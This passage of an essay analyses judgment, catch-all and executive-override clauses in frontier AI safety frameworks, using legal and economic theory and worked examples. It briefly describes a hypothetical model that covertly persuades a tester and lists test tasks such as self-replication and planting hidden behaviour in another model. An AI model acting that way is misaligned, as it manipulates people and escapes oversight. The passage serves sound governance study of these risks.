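# Residual-judgment and catch-all clauses in frontier AI safety frameworks

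## What these clauses are and the question they raise

A frontier safety framework is a document explaining how a developer of highly capable AI models assesses and limits the most severe risks from them. Most frameworks require the company to strengthen safeguards or hold a model back once it has certain dangerous capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by December 2025. Publication was voluntary at first, but California now requires it of large developers.

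Even after a model has been tested, someone still has to decide whether it has really crossed a threshold in the safety framework, what to do about a danger the framework doesn't list, and who has the last word when advisers and executives disagree. A *residual-judgment clause* leaves a decision to someone's judgment after the tests are over. A *catch-all clause* is meant to cover risks outside the framework's named categories. Such clauses are often only a sentence or two long, but important decisions depend on them.

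### From a threat to a safeguard

The process starts with what developers call a threat model, a description of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. Staff and outside specialists work this out. METR lists biological weapons among the most common concerns, along with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In a threat model for biological weapons, a person with basic scientific training might get enough help from the AI model to make a known pathogen that they could not otherwise make.

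Next the company writes a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The threshold is usually described in words rather than numbers. For example, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they leave room to adapt while understanding of these risks is still developing. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks.

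Nobody can safely run the experiment that a threshold like this describes, so the company tests for proxies. It may take a version of the model that rarely refuses and ask it how to troubleshoot laboratory work, to estimate how much help a determined misuser could get. Before running automated tests, the company sets *indicators*, which are scores that suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Slower work can follow, such as probing by human specialists or studies in a real laboratory.

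Then somebody compares the scores with the indicators and makes a *determination*, the formal decision that the model has or has not crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them is not enough to show that it has. The company also treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on ability, because users may later find better ways to draw ability out. Scores can therefore overstate or understate the danger, so OpenAI bases its determination on "holistic judgment" as well as on the scores.

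If the company concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, it applies safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, restricting access, and guarding the model's files against theft. Someone must then judge whether these safeguards are enough and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar process, in which capability analyses lead to explicit determinations of whether a risk is acceptable.

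Judgment also shapes the early steps. OpenAI fully tracks a category of risk only if it can measure the relevant capability, among other conditions, so its main list omits dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. Many frameworks also link capabilities only loosely to actual harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes that a developer's risk threshold can often be inferred only from the response the developer chooses, such as restricting access or delaying a release, and is not supported by measurable evidence of harm.

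### Three families of clause

One type of clause governs how a developer decides whether a model is over a threshold. A committee or an officer makes a qualitative judgment based on the test scores and anything that bears on them, such as doubts about a test's design or something the specialists noticed. At OpenAI, this is the job of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body that reviews evidence and makes recommendations to leadership.

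Catch-all clauses form another family. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI governance documents, summarises an early example. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included a process for identifying unknown risks. These clauses vary a lot in force, from requiring a company to look for risks outside its list to only permitting it to act if it finds any.

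The last family is *override powers*, which let executives or a board reject a recommendation or reverse a decision. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, can reject the SAG's advice or decide without it, and the board can reverse that decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who carries out and interprets the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

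Powers in all three families also differ in whether they can increase or reduce caution. A *stop-only power* can only increase it. For example, Anthropic's policy lists situations in which the company commits to delay, and introduces the list by noting that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the list does not cover. Nobody could cite that sentence to justify a release, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pause either, which is the usual weakness of stop-only clauses.

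A *two-way power* can either add caution or remove it. The final say of OpenAI's leadership is one example. The board's authority to reverse decisions is another, on its wording, because nothing limits it to blocking releases. A company may use a two-way power cautiously. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were. That is how people have used the clause so far, but "holistic judgment" would also allow the opposite finding.

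### A model that passes its tests

Suppose a company has trained a new model whose scores fall below every indicator, but the specialists who tested it are uneasy. One saw it catch a mistake in a laboratory procedure. The question sets don't test for mistakes of that kind, and she would expect only an experienced colleague to spot one. Another gave up a firmly held opinion during a long session with the model and noticed only afterwards how it had persuaded him. The company's framework covers biology but has no category for persuasion.

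If the framework consisted only of fixed tests, the company would owe no extra safeguards, and the specialists' notes would have no effect.

A clause on qualitative assessment lets the committee take up the biologist's worry. The committee may find that the model has crossed the threshold, ask for deeper study before deciding, or attribute the episode to luck and clear the model. At most, such a clause requires somebody to consider the evidence. The company has to do more where a framework requires an *affirmative case*, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough or is below a threshold. Low scores are then not enough on their own, and the company has to explain why its argument holds despite the biologist's observation.

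A company needs a catch-all clause to cover concerns about persuasion. A strong clause would require it to assess the risk before release and withhold the model if it could not do so, while a weak one would let it release the model on schedule with a promise of further research.

Override powers matter once the committee has given its advice. If the committee sides with the specialists and recommends a delay, a chief executive with a two-way power may release the model anyway. If the committee clears the model, the same executive may read the notes and hold the release. An executive with a stop-only power could hold the model back but could not release it over the committee's objection. The same facts can therefore lead to a release, a delay or another month of testing, and in each case the company could truthfully say it had followed its framework.

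Real cases come close to this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that test results "in addition to expert assessments" led the company to conclude that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. The tests themselves had given cause for concern in that case. Cases where the scores were reassuring but the testers were worried are probably harder to find in public documents, because a company that dismisses such a worry has little reason to publish it.

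A low score might also mislead for mundane reasons. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Researchers often shared a single access point with a usage cap, so they could not run large or thorough evaluations in the time they had.

### Does passing the tests end the duty?

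The risk here is a *narrowing of responsibility*, the tendency to treat passing the specified tests as all a developer has to do. A company first lists tests to find dangers. But once it has published the list and promised to follow it, people can come to judge the company by whether it kept that promise, leaving nobody responsible for dangers the tests don't cover.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) grounds this worry in the difference between safety and security. An international engineering standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and society's values determine what is tolerable. Computer security means enforcing a policy that the system's owner writes. Singhal argues that frontier frameworks resemble security more than safety because the developer picks the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards, so a company can fully satisfy its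 framework while the system remains unsafe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a related point using Chernobyl and cybersecurity incidents. Parts that each work correctly can fail in combination, so meeting a specification does not establish that the whole is safe, and treating benchmarks as safety repeats the old mistake of assuming that it does.

It is less clear how far this describes AI companies. Singhal treats how effective the frameworks are as an open empirical question, and the disasters are analogies. We would need evidence from inside the companies to show that people examine a model less closely once it has passed.

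Residual-judgment and catch-all clauses seem like the natural remedy, because a company that must consider all the evidence cannot excuse itself by pointing to clean test results. Samadi (2026) makes a similar defence in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, arguing that judgment at the frontier is unavoidable and that the frameworks' achievement is to bring it into a documented process, where named people receive the evidence and accept the remaining risk. Outsiders can then ask which report a release relied on and who approved it. Samadi concedes that discretion remains, and that the published summary may give readers the outcome without fully showing how it was reached.

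The rival answer is that the clauses give the discretion that thresholds were supposed to remove back to people whom no outsider can check. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) graded each provision of OpenAI's framework by how strongly it directs the people it addresses, from allowing an action to demanding it. They found that the framework requests some evaluations but demands none, and that it allows the chief executive to set aside every safety recommendation. Part of this result comes from a strict standard. They stress that the framework is materially only a PDF file, and by that measure no voluntary policy could demand anything. Their finding about the chief executive does not depend on that standard, since OpenAI states outright that its leadership may decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).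 MIRI, a research institute that considers disaster the most likely result of superintelligence, makes a related criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, arguing that the companies present their risk management as transparent without showing the work behind it.

Samadi agrees with Coggins and colleagues about who makes the final decision at OpenAI. They differ over how valuable a written record of that decision is when the company that made it also writes, and may redact, the public account. Singhal's argument also counts against the optimistic answer, because a clause that invites broader judgment still leaves that judgment to the developer. The answer may differ between clauses, though, and much depends on details that a reader can look up.

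### Four questions to put to a clause

1. Who may invoke it? In the imagined case the specialists know the most, yet none of the clauses gives them a decision. It matters whether the power lies with a committee, an executive or a board, and who appoints whom. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the SAG, the body that advises it.

2. In which direction does it work? A mistaken use of a stop-only power costs time, money and whatever good the model would have done. A mistaken use of a two-way power can put a dangerous model into the world, so it calls for firmer answers to the questions about records and outsiders.

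3. Must anyone record the reasons? Without a record, nobody can later tell a considered exception from a convenient one. OpenAI undertakes to write down why it finds a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and this gives a later reader something to check. Powers that nobody uses are a harder case. If a catch-all clause lies idle, an outsider cannot tell whether the company looked for unlisted dangers and found none or never looked.

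4. Who outside the company can see the decision, and who can contest it? These come apart. In some circumstances Anthropic must give outside reviewers a nearly complete version of its risk assessment and ask them to publish their disagreements, but its executives still decide. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where it sees a need, and its framework gives the readers of that account no means of appeal.

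## Older arguments about rules and discretion

Lawyers and economists argued about clauses like these long before AI safety frameworks existed. People who write a tax code, a supply contract or a central bank's mandate must decide how much to settle in advance and how much to leave to whoever applies it later. Legal writers mostly explain why some discretion is unavoidable, while economists ask who ends up with it and why that person or institution might do better without it.

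### Deciding in advance or afterwards

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a *rule*, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a *standard*. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, but a court or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards, for the case at hand.

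Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards largely as a matter of cost. Rules cost more to write because somebody has to investigate in advance, while standards cost more to use because each person has to predict what they require and a court may then have to decide. Suppose a rule costs F to write and r per use, while a standard costs a smaller sum f to write and a larger sum s per use. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of uses exceeds (F − f)/(s − r). If the rule costs 100 units more to write and saves 2 units per use, it is cheaper after 50 uses. The analysis therefore favours rules for common, similar situations and standards for rare, varied ones.

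Frontier safety frameworks contain both rules and standards. An indicator is a rule, while a capability threshold described in words is a standard, because the company settles exactly what it means only when deciding whether a model has reached it. Each developer releases few frontier models a year and each differs from the last, so on Kaplow's reasoning we should expect frameworks to leave a good deal to judgment. But in ordinary law a court with no stake in the answer interprets the standard, whereas under a framework the company that wants to release the model interprets it.

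Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. Both rules and standards can be simple or complex. A safety framework may have dozens of pages on committees and reports and still leave open what counts as too dangerous.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that no rule can settle every case, however much effort goes into writing it. His example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers a car but may or may not cover roller skates or a child's electric toy car. General words have clear cases and doubtful ones, and whoever applies the rule has to choose how to treat the doubtful ones. Hart called this feature *open texture*.

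H. L. A. Hart gave two reasons why rules should not try to settle every case beforehand. Rule-makers do not know every fact that will turn up, and so they do not fully know what they want. The people who banned vehicles from a park had decided that quiet mattered more than drivers' convenience, but not whether it mattered more than children's pleasure in toy cars, because nobody had thought of toy cars. Anyone who fixes the meaning of "vehicle" anyway is settling such questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

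Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied with a harder case, a military truck "in perfect working order" that some citizens want to mount in the park as a war memorial. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that although the truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, Fuller thought we could not say whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. If he was right, purpose matters even in cases that look clear. Similarly, a model might score far above an indicator in biology only because the answers had leaked into its training data, and the danger might be absent.

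H. L. A. Hart thought fixed rules were still useful despite their open texture. A rule works well where one feature of a situation nearly always outweighs the rest, as with killing, and where the exceptions are few enough to list. Where cases vary too much, the legislature can set a vague standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and have an agency that knows the industry write the details. Or the law can require due care and let a court decide afterwards whether someone took it. Both techniques leave the final decision to someone other than the regulated firm.

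### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that a contract covering every eventuality would cost too much to write. They distinguish specific rights, which the contract lists, from *residual control rights*, which cover everything else and belong to the asset's owner. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and then discovers demand for more. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more.

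This Hart is the economist Oliver Hart, whose Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives an example closer to public safety. American governments write detailed contracts with private prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care and education. Hart and two colleagues argued that these contracts still leave large gaps over the use of force and the quality of guards, so a company can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaking its contract. A government that owned the prison could forbid this. Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent. He also sees a drawback in taking control away from the company, since a warden who keeps the savings has more reason to look for better methods.

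An AI developer owns its models, so it decides whatever its framework leaves out, subject to the law. Deleting a residual-judgment clause would leave that discretion in place and remove only the clause's terms on who decides and on what evidence. This weakens the complaint that such clauses give discretion back to the company, at least for catch-all clauses, because the company already had discretion over unlisted dangers. The complaint is stronger against override powers, which let executives withdraw specific commitments the company made in its framework.

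Grossman and Hart think the owner cannot bind itself to use its residual rights only when doing so would help. Those rights cover situations that nobody could describe in advance, so nobody can write an enforceable promise about when to use them. A chief executive who promises to overrule the safety staff only in deserving cases has the same problem.

Contract theorists also distinguish *observable* facts, which the parties can see, from *verifiable* facts, which they can also prove to a third party such as a court. In Grossman and Hart's model, each manager can see the other's effort but can't prove it to a judge, so a contract that rewarded effort would be unenforceable.

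Test scores are fairly easy to verify, because an outsider with access to the model and the questions can run the test again. The impression of the uneasy biologist in the imagined case is harder to verify. Her manager may find it convincing and still have little to show a regulator except her word. The public is also in a weaker position than the publisher. The theory assumes that both parties see the same facts and can renegotiate when something new comes up, but people outside an AI company often cannot see the evidence and take no part in the negotiation.

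A well-designed contract can sometimes make an observable fact verifiable. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole described how in 1999, and Hart explains their scheme with a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. Both sides know the mine's costs, but no court could establish them. Under the contract, the mine manager announces her cost, and the plant may challenge the figure by naming a lower one. If it does, she pays a large fine to a third party and then chooses whether to supply coal at a price halfway between the two figures. She would lose money at that price if her announcement were true, so accepting shows that she lied, and the plant receives the fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine of the same size for a false challenge. Because the manager can foresee these outcomes, she tells the truth at the start.

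Hart accepts the logic but knows of no contract that uses such a scheme, and he concludes that people are not fully rational. A commentary on VoxEU says the Maskin-Tirole argument led him to move nearly all of his recent work away from residual control rights. A more basic problem for AI frameworks is that the scheme needs a challenger who already knows the truth. An outside reviewer could be that challenger only with access to the evidence behind a decision.

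### Why a decision-maker might tie its own hands

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that discretion can lead to worse results than a rule, even when the decision-maker means well and is free to do what the rule would have required. Suppose society would prefer to have no houses on a flood plain but would want dams to protect any that were built. A government could keep people away by refusing to build dams, but only if they believed it. They expect the government to give in once the houses are standing, so they build there, and the government then builds the dams. Everyone ends up worse off than under a law against building on the flood plain, even though each decision was the best one available at the time.

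The paper's two-period model makes the mechanism exact. The government sets policies π₁ and π₂, people make choices x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's choices respond to policy. People make their first choice with an eye to the policy they expect later, so x₁ depends on π₂. By the second period x₁ lies in the past, and a government with discretion picks π₂ so that

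∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could commit itself at the start would include one more term in the sum before setting it to zero:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

The policy people expect later affects what they do first. For example, people may build houses on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect them from floods later. Discretion gives the best result only if expected policy has no such effect.

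Kydland and Prescott stress that policy can go wrong in this way even when policymakers are not "stupid or evil." Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds this surprising because, while it is easy to see why people complain about a greedy despot, here policy goes wrong even in a society of identical households.

Something similar could happen at an AI company that promises to withhold dangerous models but keeps the final say. Sales staff sign up customers, investors put in money and engineers plan the next product, all expecting the leaders to release the model. When the test results arrive, a delay costs far more than it would have if nobody had counted on the release. The leaders may then sincerely judge that releasing is best. Self-interest makes this worse, because the company collects the revenue from a release and bears only part of any harm.

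The case for binding oneself also has conditions. Kydland and Prescott want economists to use a tested theory to choose rules, and nobody has a tested theory of how scores on a biology exam translate into deaths. Their practical advice is easier to apply. They favour rules simple enough that "it is obvious when a policymaker deviates", and suggest making them slow to change except in emergencies. A stop-only power fits this advice quite well, since it restricts the company only from choices it expects to be tempted to make.

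### A duty wider than the list

The worry about the narrowing of responsibility rests on a moral argument, which has four premises:

1. A company that makes something capable of grave harm has a duty to take reasonable care against the harms it can foresee.
2. What it can foresee on the day of release includes things it learned after writing its tests, such as what the testers noticed.
3. A fixed list of tests covers only the dangers its authors had thought of and knew how to measure.
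4. Doing part of what a duty requires does not discharge it.

It follows that passing the tests cannot, by itself, discharge the duty.

H. L. A. Hart's account of negligence supports the middle premises. Stopping, looking and listening are typical ways to take care near traffic, but he points out that they may not be enough, and would be useless where looking could not avert the danger. They may also do more harm than good if they delay a driver who is taking a man to hospital as he bleeds to death, so nobody can write down in advance what care will require.

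The conclusion is fairly modest, because "reasonable" leaves room for the cost of precautions and "foresee" excludes dangers that nobody could have known about. A company that passes its tests may well have done enough, but if so, that is partly because nothing else it knew suggested danger.

Tests for dangerous capabilities matter only as evidence about danger, and other evidence can outweigh them. Comparing them to the rule of the road therefore does not defeat the argument. A driver who keeps to the prescribed side need not ask whether it is the safer one, because the point of the rule is that everybody follows it, but the tests have no such value as a convention.

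A more serious objection is that outsiders have no ground for blaming the company if the duty has no fixed content and they cannot tell whether the company met it. Such a duty seems to serve no purpose, and a short list of requirements that outsiders can check might be better.

H. L. A. Hart uses scorekeeping to argue that someone can have the last word and still be bound by a standard. In a game with an official scorer, the scorer's rulings are final, but a scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has still made a mistake, even if nobody can correct it. Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so he can never be wrong. A chief executive with the final say over a release can likewise decide wrongly, and colleagues who know the evidence can fairly blame him for it.

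However, the players in Hart's game can see the batsman, so if the scorer keeps getting it wrong, they can say that they are no longer playing cricket. People who hear only the final score could not tell cricket from "scorer's discretion", and the public is often in their position. It may have no fair ground for blaming a company over a particular release, but it can still blame the company for withholding the evidence. Outsiders can check whether a company published its reasons and whether it let an independent reviewer read the full evidence, and a fixed rule could require both. The objection is a good argument for firm rules about records and access, but it gives no reason to think that a company's duty of care is limited to the tests.

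### One hundred models

The effect of a discretionary power depends heavily on its direction. Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 15 models, 6 of them dangerous and 9 safe. If the developers simply follow the test, they release the other 85, including 4 dangerous ones.

Now the example also includes a reviewer whose only power is to stop a release. She is uneasy about 7 of the unflagged models and holds them back. Of those 7, 2 are dangerous and 5 are safe, so 2 dangerous models reach the public instead of 4.

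With a two-way power she can also clear models that the test flagged. If commercial pressure biases her judgment, she might clear 8 of them, 2 dangerous and 6 safe, and the number of dangerous releases rises back to 4. An accurate reviewer would clear only the 6 safe ones, and dangerous releases would stay at 2.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models released | Safe models released | Total released |
|---|---|---|---|
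| Test alone | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Stop-only reviewer | 2 | 76 | 78 |
| Two-way reviewer with a commercial bias | 4 | 82 | 86 |
| Accurate two-way reviewer | 2 | 82 | 84 |

The accurate two-way reviewer does best, letting out 6 more safe models than the stop-only reviewer and no additional dangerous ones. The biased two-way reviewer lets out the same 6 safe models but also 2 more dangerous ones. This makes her worse than the stop-only reviewer if one dangerous release does more than three times as much harm as withholding one safe model. If it does 100 times as much, the two-way power is worth granting only if the reviewer has more than a 97 per cent chance of being accurate.

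An outsider who sees only the releases cannot tell which reviewer is in charge. He doesn't know how many of the 100 models were dangerous, so he cannot judge whether 84, 86 or 78 is the right total. A biased reviewer who cleared 2 dangerous and 4 safe models would also release 84, the same number as the accurate one.

Waiting for disasters would tell us little about the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose each dangerous model on the market has a 5 per cent chance of causing a visible disaster within a year. The chance of a year without a disaster is about 81 per cent with four such models and 90 per cent with two, so a quiet year is only weak evidence that the reviewer is accurate.

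An outside observer would learn more if the developers published which models the test had flagged. If the reviewer could only stop releases, the observer could check that limit by seeing whether any flagged model came out, but he still could not tell whether the reviewer was stopping the right models. If the reviewer could also release flagged models, the observer would see 6 or 8 of them released and would need to know the reasons for each.

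### Evidence from accounting and from experiments

UK accounting has long had a two-way power of this kind. Companies normally follow detailed accounting standards, but the law also requires their accounts to give a "true and fair view" of their finances. A company must depart from a standard, or from a detailed provision of the law, if following it would prevent a true and fair view. This *true and fair override* can make a company's figures look better or worse. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's accounting watchdog, reserves it for exceptional circumstances and expects ordinary compliance to be enough in the "vast majority" of cases, according to Accountancy Age's *FRC: True and fair overrides accounting standards* (2014). A company that uses the override must disclose the departure, the reasons and the effect, so researchers can study these cases.

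Livne and McNichols (2001), in *An Empirical Investigation of the True and Fair Override*, examined whether managers used the override opportunistically. They compared UK public companies that had used it between 1998 and 2000 with companies of similar size in the same industries. In this early version of the paper, they found no sign that companies invoked the override in response to falling performance, and the companies that used it performed about as well as the others.

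The version that Livne and McNichols published in 2009 is less reassuring. Among companies that quantified the effect, the overrides significantly increased reported income and equity. Companies with overrides that the paper classes as more costly reported weaker performance. Those with the most costly overrides also had less informative accounts and lower-quality earnings than the comparison companies. The less costly overrides showed none of these problems.

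So the trouble seems to lie in a minority of cases, which an average could easily hide. The study does not prove bad motives, since a struggling company may run into more situations that the standards fit badly. But the adjustments tended to flatter the company, as one would expect from a biased reviewer who could adjust in either direction. Livne and McNichols could detect this tendency only because companies had to disclose what they did. It is also unclear how much the override matters in practice. In *True and Fair Override*, Garvey, Parte and colleagues (2021) ask whether it reflects a real commitment to principles or lip service to an idea that accountants rarely apply.

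Psychologists have tested making people explain their judgments as a possible remedy. People can be held accountable for how their decisions turned out (*outcome accountability*) or for how they reached them (*process accountability*). With rare catastrophes, outcomes come too late to be much use, so a safety reviewer will mostly have to answer for her process.

Having to answer to someone improves judgment only under some conditions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large experimental literature on when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. People are most self-critical when they know, before forming a view, that they will have to explain it to someone well informed whose opinion they cannot guess. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their view towards it.

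*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a later review chapter, covers experiments that mostly highlight the benefits of process accountability, though it also points to blind spots in that research. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which participants made judgments from several cues. Process accountability consistently beat outcome accountability on simple tasks, where each cue counts separately, but the advantage did not extend to complex tasks, where the meaning of one cue depends on the others. Judging whether a model is dangerous is probably closer to a complex task, since skill at troubleshooting laboratory work, for instance, matters more in a model that can also plan the experiment.

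*Do the Right Thing* examined the question outside the laboratory, using a simulated meeting about an advertisement with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could push them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. A safety reviewer who answers only to executives eager for a launch may be under the same pressure, and asking her for more written justification could make it worse. Answering to experts outside the company whose verdict she could not predict would be closer to the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability helps.

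## 2023 and 2024: from fixed tests to a reasoned case

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), relied on numbers more than any of its later ones. Anthropic promised to test its models at fixed intervals and to pause training if a model crossed a test threshold before the right safeguards were ready. Thirteen months later, it replaced most of the numbers with a requirement to argue that each model was still far enough from being dangerous. OpenAI published its first framework between these two versions and left more to judgment from the start.

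### How Anthropic's numbers worked

The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would protect the model's files against criminals and terrorists. It would release the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. The policy did not yet define ASL-4, but Anthropic promised to define it before training its first ASL-3 model.

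The tests had to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic measured progress in *effective compute*, roughly the computing power needed to train an equally able model without any improvement in methods. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the initial training. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would trigger the warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous.

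If D is the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, the tests trigger at D/6. In the worst case Anthropic tests a model just below that point and does not test again until it has grown fourfold, to

4 × D/6 ≈ 0.67D.

The alarm then goes off while the model can still grow by half before becoming dangerous. If the true buffer were only threefold, the same model could grow from just under D/3 to 4 × D/3, or about 1.33D, and would already be dangerous at the next test. The scheme therefore depended on knowing the true size of the buffer.

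A model counted as ASL-3 if it had a dangerous capability immediately or would have it after further work costing less than 1 per cent of its training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, Anthropic had to consider what someone could draw out of it for less than $1 million. Training the model to refuse harmful requests did not affect this assessment, because someone who stole the model's files could almost certainly undo that training within the same budget.

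The most exact rule concerned autonomy. Anthropic listed five tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as building a simple computer worm or planting a hidden behaviour in another language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the test's threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Even under this rule, the result depended partly on luck. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each independent try would pass any given task about 65 per cent of the time. It would pass at least three of the five, and so reach the threshold, about 77 per cent of the time.

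Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them substantially. It had no tests for misuse ready to publish. It planned to start with biological weapons, settling the threat models first, then the capabilities that mattered, then the evaluations. So Anthropic had specified its tests in advance for only one of the two ASL-3 dangers.

The first policy also let Anthropic set a test result aside. If a model reached a test's threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate whether the test had been "overly conservative". If it had been, and the model was not close to having the dangerous capability, the company could write new tests and resume training. This power was hard to use quietly because Anthropic first had to change the published policy, which required its board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust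 (LTBT), a separate governance body.

A separate clause covered extreme emergencies. If, say, a rogue state were heading recklessly towards a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent, Anthropic "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". It would loosen them only in consultation with governments and would make its case in public as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening them. Anthropic refused to judge its models by *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose, because it feared a "race to the bottom".

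### OpenAI's scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, set up a scorecard with four main categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in each category, both with and without safeguards. It could deploy a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop one further only if every rating with safeguards was high or below.

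A model rated high in biology could therefore still be released if its safeguards lowered the rating to medium. Restricting access to trusted users might be one way to lower it. The release decision depended heavily on a judgment of how well the safeguards worked.

OpenAI described the levels in words. A model with medium persuasive ability could write as convincingly as a typical newspaper opinion piece, while a critical one could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The tester in the imagined case, whom a model talked out of a firm opinion, would have had a category for his worry in OpenAI's framework but not in Anthropic's policy. But OpenAI called its levels speculative, and its sample scorecard listed many of the results as "X%" and "Y%". Readers could see what kind of test the company had in mind but not what score would matter.

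OpenAI planned to run its tests at least whenever effective compute more than doubled, a tighter interval than Anthropic's. It relied on forecasts rather than a fixed buffer. If staff predicted that a model would reach a dangerous level, the company had to have safeguards ready by the time it did.

As under OpenAI's later framework, leadership could decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which had no power to "filibuster", and the board could reverse leadership's decision. The board could also order a different course of action, and it received the safety team's monthly reports and the relevant documents without having to ask. These arrangements attracted attention partly because OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, a month earlier and then reinstated him. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, refers to those events when it asks whether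 the right people were making safety decisions.

The framework ends with two worked scenarios, one about persuasion and one about cyberattacks. In both, the safety team raises the alarm, the SAG and then leadership agree, and the board lets the decision stand. OpenAI gave no example of leadership rejecting advice or of the board stepping in, which is when an override power matters. In May 2024 the company set up a Safety and Security Committee of the board, which OpenAI (2025) describes as overseeing major model releases.

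Outsiders had a smaller role. Independent auditors would check the scorecard tests as often as the SAG decided, or when leadership or the board requested an audit. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the board's power to overrule but called a stronger commitment to outside evaluation desirable. OpenAI's scenarios include an audit before release, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

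### The search for unknown dangers

OpenAI wrote that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive", and it assigned its Preparedness team, which ran the tests, to look for "unknown unknowns". The team would follow research and watch for misuse. If it found a new kind of catastrophic risk, it would draft a change to the framework, set out the evidence for and against, and send the case to the SAG, which would pass it to leadership for a decision. In urgent cases the team could ask for a faster process.

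This was a fairly demanding catch-all clause, because a named team had a continuing duty to search for unknown risks and a regular way to report to the board. It was much weaker on how to handle a model before leadership approved a new category for such a risk. The sample scorecard has a row for "Unknown Unknowns", rated low both with and without safeguards, but OpenAI defined no levels for that row. Nobody could tell what would count as high, so the limits on deployment were hard to apply.

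The workstream left almost no public trace. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists six releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, that came with published safety findings. None of them appears to have included a report from the workstream or a new category it proposed, and OpenAI dropped the workstream when it rewrote the framework in 2025. The team may have done useful work in its monthly reports, which the framework made available to the board and, with redactions, to staff, but not to the public. If the team searched hard and found nothing, OpenAI could have said so in a page or two without revealing anything dangerous.

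### What companies promised in Seoul

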